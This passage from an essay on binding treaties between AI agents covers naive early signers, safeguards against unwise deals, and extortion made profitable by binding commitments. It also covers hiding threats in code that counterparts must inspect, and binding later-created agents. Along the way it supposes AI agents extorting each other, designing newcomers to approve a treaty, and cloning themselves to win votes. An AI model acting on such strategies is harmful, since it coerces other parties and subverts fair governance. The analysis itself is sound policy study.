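Parties that sign early know the least about what they are giving up. Moorhouse's example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and had no experience of shares, so they sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of insiders became enormously wealthy. An AI agent might likewise sign away a resource before discovering its uses.

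Moorhouse suggests several safeguards. Parties might have to show that they understand a deal before they make it, and a rule could stop anyone from committing more than, say, 10% of their future resources. The parties could also let a future AI model they agree on cancel a deal that was unwise given what they could have known at the time.

That last idea goes much further than current law. Article 48 of the Vienna Convention excuses a state only if it was wrong about a fact that it assumed to exist when it signed and that was essential to its consent. A bad forecast doesn't count. Under the broader rule, a party that was merely unlucky would always have reason to call its bad luck a mistake. If the judge accepted such claims too easily, the parties would in effect have an ordinary exit clause and would need their reserve weapons again.

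Some parties sign terms they know are bad because the alternative is worse. The United States ended its occupation of Cuba in 1902 only after Cuba agreed to provide land for American naval bases. A 1934 treaty keeps the lease of Guantánamo Bay in force until both governments agree to change it or the United States abandons the base. Helfer cites it as a rare example of a treaty that effectively prevents one side from withdrawing. Cuba's government has objected to the base since the 1959 revolution, but the United States still operates it.

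The power to make binding promises could make such bargains more common, because it makes threats more profitable. Suppose A can destroy property worth 10 to B, but only for one year, and B's income is 1 a year. If B can't bind itself, it will stop paying once the danger has passed, so A can extort at most one year's income. If B can bind itself, A can demand 0.9 a year forever. At a 10% yearly discount rate, this costs B 9, so B is better off signing than losing the property.

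Binding promises can also make a threat more credible, since A could commit to attacking even if the attack would hurt A as well. As mentioned earlier, Leskelä argues that threats are harder to prove than offers because the victim can refuse to help verify them. Similarly, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if nobody paid. A threat carried out by a crude automatic device is an exception, because it can be verified without the victim's help.

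This reply is less reassuring if agents regularly inspect each other to check that they are keeping their treaties. A could put its threat in the code that B has to read anyway. B could protect itself by accepting only a verdict on whether A was keeping the treaty, but it would then learn less about A.

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by unlawfully threatening or using force. Leskelä hopes that agents would similarly build a rule against extortion into any system that verifies their commitments.

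But such a rule might cancel treaties that both sides need. In the earlier example of preventive war, both sides preferred a binding equal split to fighting, but B would sign it under threat of attack. If the enforcer could later cancel the treaty because of that threat, A would have no reason to trust the treaty and might attack after all.

### Agents created after the signing

A permanent treaty also binds agents that did not exist when the parties signed it. If the number of agents grew by 5% a year, only about 1 in 130 of the agents that existed a century later would have signed it. States bind future citizens too, but those citizens can usually persuade a later government to renegotiate or leave.

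The signatories might avoid complaints by creating only agents that approved of the treaty, but approval they had designed would be no evidence that the treaty's terms were good. MacAskill worries that choosing later beings' values could entrench the moral views of the time, because moral progress may depend on new minds that their creators have not shaped too closely.

Letting newcomers vote on amendments would give them a say and might help the treaty last, since national constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend. But a signatory could then create a million copies of itself to win a vote. The treaty could prevent this by giving each signatory's side a fixed share of the votes, however many agents it created. A newcomer that disagreed with its own side would then have little more say than if it had no vote.
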